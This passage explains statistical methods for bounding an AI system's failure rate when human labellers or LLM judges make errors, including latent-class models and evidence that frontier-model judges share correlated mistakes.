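The limits on s and f may come from an audit with imperfect reference labels. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows that the possible values of s and f are then linked, and that ignoring the link makes the range for θ wider than necessary. Every mark in the audit is either a real failure or a false alarm. If s is lower than the audit suggests, more of the marks must be false alarms, so s and f can't both take the low values that would put θ at its upper end.

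### The weakest assumption that supports a claim

An evaluator can also start from the claim and work out how good the labeller must be to support it. This is a form of *sensitivity analysis* (unrelated to the sensitivity s), which examines how a conclusion changes with its assumptions. To claim that θ is below c, the evaluator needs s to be above p/c. With p = 3%, the labeller must catch more than 30% of failures to support a claim of "below 10%", and more than 75% to support "below 4%".

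No value of the sensitivity s is enough on its own to support a claim of "below 3%", because all the marks could be real failures. The evaluator would also have to show that some of the marks are false alarms. If the false-alarm rate f is at least 1%, a sensitivity of 68% is enough.

If the labeller marks none of 3,000 outputs as failures, the upper bound on p is 0.1%, so an evaluator could report that "failures are below 1% unless the labeller misses more than 90% of them". Readers can then judge how plausible such a high miss rate is. Reporting only that failures are below 0.1% would leave out the assumption that the labeller catches every failure.

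Evaluators more often test their conclusions by simulating random mistakes. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which compares the safety of models across countries, ran 1,000 simulations that randomly flipped labels at the observed rates of disagreement. The ranking of the models hardly changed. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't rule out systematic bias, such as a judge that is lenient towards one model or one language. A worst-case range allows for such errors, so it is much wider than the spread of results in a simulation.

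### Combining limits with a few human labels

A range from limits alone makes no use of the human labels an evaluator may have. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, combine the two. Their method is for a judge whose exact error rates are unknown but lie within known limits:

1. People and the judge both label a small sample. Each output falls into one of four groups: caught failures, with probability θs; missed failures, θ(1 − s); false alarms, (1 − θ)f; and correctly passed outputs, (1 − θ)(1 − f).
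2. The judge alone labels a much larger sample, in which it marks each output with probability f + (s − f)θ.
3. The evaluator sets a lower and an upper limit on s and on f, for instance from an earlier audit on a similar task.
4. A computer searches for the values of θ, s and f within those limits that make all the observed labels most probable.

Without the limits, the method is ordinary maximum likelihood, which was about as accurate as PPI++ in the experiments, so the gain comes from the limits. In one test, a small language model classified toxic comments and Llama 3.1 8B judged whether each classification was correct, with 50 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. The constrained method had a lower mean squared error than every other practical method in the comparison. It was more accurate than calculating the PPI++ estimate and then forcing it into the range the limits allow.

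The method also did best when Shen and colleagues took the limits from a different dataset. That was a fairly easy test, because the judge's s and f were similar on the two datasets (94.8% and 93.9% for s, 6.3% and 5.3% for f). Even that one-point difference in f would matter when failures are rare.

Wrong limits on the judge's error rates bias the estimate. When Shen and colleagues centred narrow limits far from the true error rates, the method lost its advantage and could do worse than PPI++. Wider limits were safer but brought a smaller gain. The earlier judge, with s = 0.8 and f = 2%, marks 2.78% of outputs as failures when the system fails 1% of the time. If the evaluator wrongly assumes that f is at least 2.5% and s is at least 0.7, the highest failure rate that fits the recorded 2.78% is about 0.4%. More judge labels make the evaluator more certain of this wrong answer, because they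 pin down the recorded rate without correcting the limits.

The main experiments compare average errors and don't test how often an upper bound lies above the true rate. They support using the method to get a better estimate from 50 human labels, but don't show that it can certify a system.

### Error rates from agreement alone

With several labellers, it is sometimes possible to estimate all their error rates without knowing the true label of any output. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for this in 1979. It first estimates each labeller's error rates by treating the majority vote as correct. It then uses those rates to calculate the probability that each output is a failure, re-estimates the error rates from those probabilities, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Statisticians call this a *latent-class model* because the true class of each output is hidden.

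The method works because of an assumption: among failures, one labeller's mistakes say nothing about another's, and the same is true among acceptable outputs. If labellers agree more often than chance predicts, the truth must then be the reason. Ameur and colleagues write this out for three judges. Let c₁₂ be the covariance of the labels from judges 1 and 2, and let T be the average product of all three judges' deviations from their own marking rates. With J₁, J₂ and J₃ for their Youden indices,

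c₁₂ = θ(1 − θ)J₁J₂ and T = θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ)J₁J₂J₃.

The other two pairs have the same kind of covariance. Dividing T² by the product of the three covariances removes the unknown indices:

T²/(c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = (1 − 2θ)²/(θ(1 − θ)).

For three judges with s = 0.8 and f = 5% and a system that fails 10% of the time, each covariance is 0.0506 and T is 0.0304. The left side is then 7.1, which fits a failure rate of 10% or 90%. If all three judges are better than chance, the positive T means the failure rate is 10%.

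Two judges' labels are not enough to estimate the failure rate and each judge's two error rates. The labels form four patterns (both judges mark a failure, neither does, only the first does, or only the second does), which gives three independent frequencies for five unknowns. In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter solved this problem for medical tests by using the same two tests on two populations with different rates of disease. This gives six independent frequencies for six unknowns, namely two disease rates and two error rates for each test. But each test's error rates have to be the same in both populations, and the two tests' errors still have to be independent given whether the patient has the disease.

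*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) tested the Hui-Walter method using two machine-learning classifiers and a breast-cancer dataset. The method estimated one classifier's two error rates to within about three percentage points, but it was much less accurate about how common the condition was. It estimated 82% in one group, where the true figure was 64%, and 3.5% in the other, where the true figure was 12.2%. An error like the second would understate a failure rate by more than a factor of three.

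### Shared blind spots

Two judges that each miss 20% of failures will both miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but the full 20% if they miss the same ones. No latent-class model can detect such a shared blind spot. For example, if a system fails 10% of the time and three judges all overlook the same fifth of its failures but make no other mistakes, all three mark 8% of outputs as failures and none marks the other 92%. Three perfect judges would produce the same labels for a system that fails 8% of the time, so the model estimates a failure rate of 8%.

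*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence between judges. This can improve on assuming independence if the model is right, but it has nothing to correct in the example, where the judges agree perfectly.

Ameur and colleagues propose a range instead. The evaluator sets a limit on how far the covariances and T may differ from what independence predicts, and the range includes every value of θ consistent with that limit. In a simulated example with a true success rate of 52.5%, assuming independence gave an estimate of 50.2%, while the correct limit gave a range of 41.3% to 59.7%. The evaluator can't determine the limit from the judges' labels and needs another source, such as human labels. Ameur and colleagues therefore recommend a random human audit as the default whenever the evaluator can afford one, with the panel of judges as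 a supplementary check.

Independence between judges' errors helps more when each judge misses more failures. If an evaluator counts an output as a failure when any judge marks it, the panel is at least as sensitive as its best member, even if the judges' errors are correlated. When two judges with s = 0.8 mark none of 3,000 outputs, θ is at most 0.125% if they miss the same failures and 0.104% if their errors are independent, so independence lowers the bound only slightly. If five judges that each catch 30% of failures mark none of the 3,000, the two bounds are 0.33% and 0.12%.

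### Whether models make the same mistakes

Most of the evidence suggests that more accurate models share more of their mistakes. Besides testing judges, Goel and colleagues compared the answers that 130 models gave on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups, even after an adjustment for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this increase. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more overlap among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying architecture.

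Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the overlap as a number of independent votes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.2 independent judges. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The Dawid-Skene method and weighted voting recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

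Kohli's reference label was the most common answer from 100 people, and a third of the items came from those people disagreed on most. Some of the models' shared errors may therefore come from a shared reading of the criterion. For example, the models called far too many pairs contradictions, perhaps because they understand the word more broadly than most people do. But if an evaluator has adopted the human reading, these are still labelling errors, and a larger panel won't remove them.

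Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On pairs from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60, and a majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with an average of 71% for the individual judges.

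If that correlation of 0.56 also held for missed failures, two judges that each miss 20% of failures would both miss 13% of them, about three times the 4% expected of independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much, because frontier models from different providers were about as correlated with one another (0.42) as Gemini models were (0.40). Strong and weak models shared few errors. Adding five small open models to six frontier ones doubled the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, and on the safety dataset it raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 67% to 71%.

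Evaluators can also mislead themselves by counting each vote as a separate observation. Hossain and colleagues compared preferred and rejected responses on samples of 100 pairs, with ten votes per pair. In 28% of the samples, the difference was statistically significant only if the test treated all 1,000 votes as independent.

### Whether the ranges are too wide to use

A regulator that tolerates a failure rate of up to 2% can't approve or reject a system based on a range of 1% to 5%. Developers may reasonably object that such a range fails to use what is widely known about modern judges, and that a single estimate would at least allow a decision.

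The interval is wide because of what the evaluator doesn't know about the labeller, and better statistics can't narrow it. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that a 95% confidence interval that is valid whatever errors the judges make must run from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time. Any method that reports a narrower interval relies on an assumption about the errors, such as independence. An evaluator who has good evidence for an assumption should use it and state it, but most of the evidence on independence is against it.

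A wide range can still settle a decision. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) considers the choice between two medical treatments when some of the outcomes are unusable, and uses Horowitz and Manski's range for the difference between them. The same calculation could compare two versions of a chatbot. Suppose 5% of each version's labels are unusable, and among the rest one version fails 10% of the time and the other 30%. Even if every unusable label corresponds to a failure for the first version and a success for the second, the first still fails 14 percentage points less often.

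Comparing midpoints is unreliable when the ranges overlap. Ameur and colleagues simulated rankings of AI agents in which the midpoint of each range was 2.5 points away from the true value. Rankings that separated two agents only if their ranges didn't overlap were consistent with the true order in all 1,000 simulations, while rankings by midpoint never recovered the exact order.

The developers' objection is strongest when the limits are guesses. If nobody has tested whether the labeller catches 60% of failures, an upper end of 5% is no better supported than a single estimate. The range still shows which test would help. With a recorded rate of 3% and a tolerance of 4%, the decision depends on whether s, the share of failures the labeller catches, is above 0.75. Leaving aside the sampling error in p, catching 11 out of 11 known failures would show this with 95% confidence, provided that those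 failures resemble the ones the system produces.
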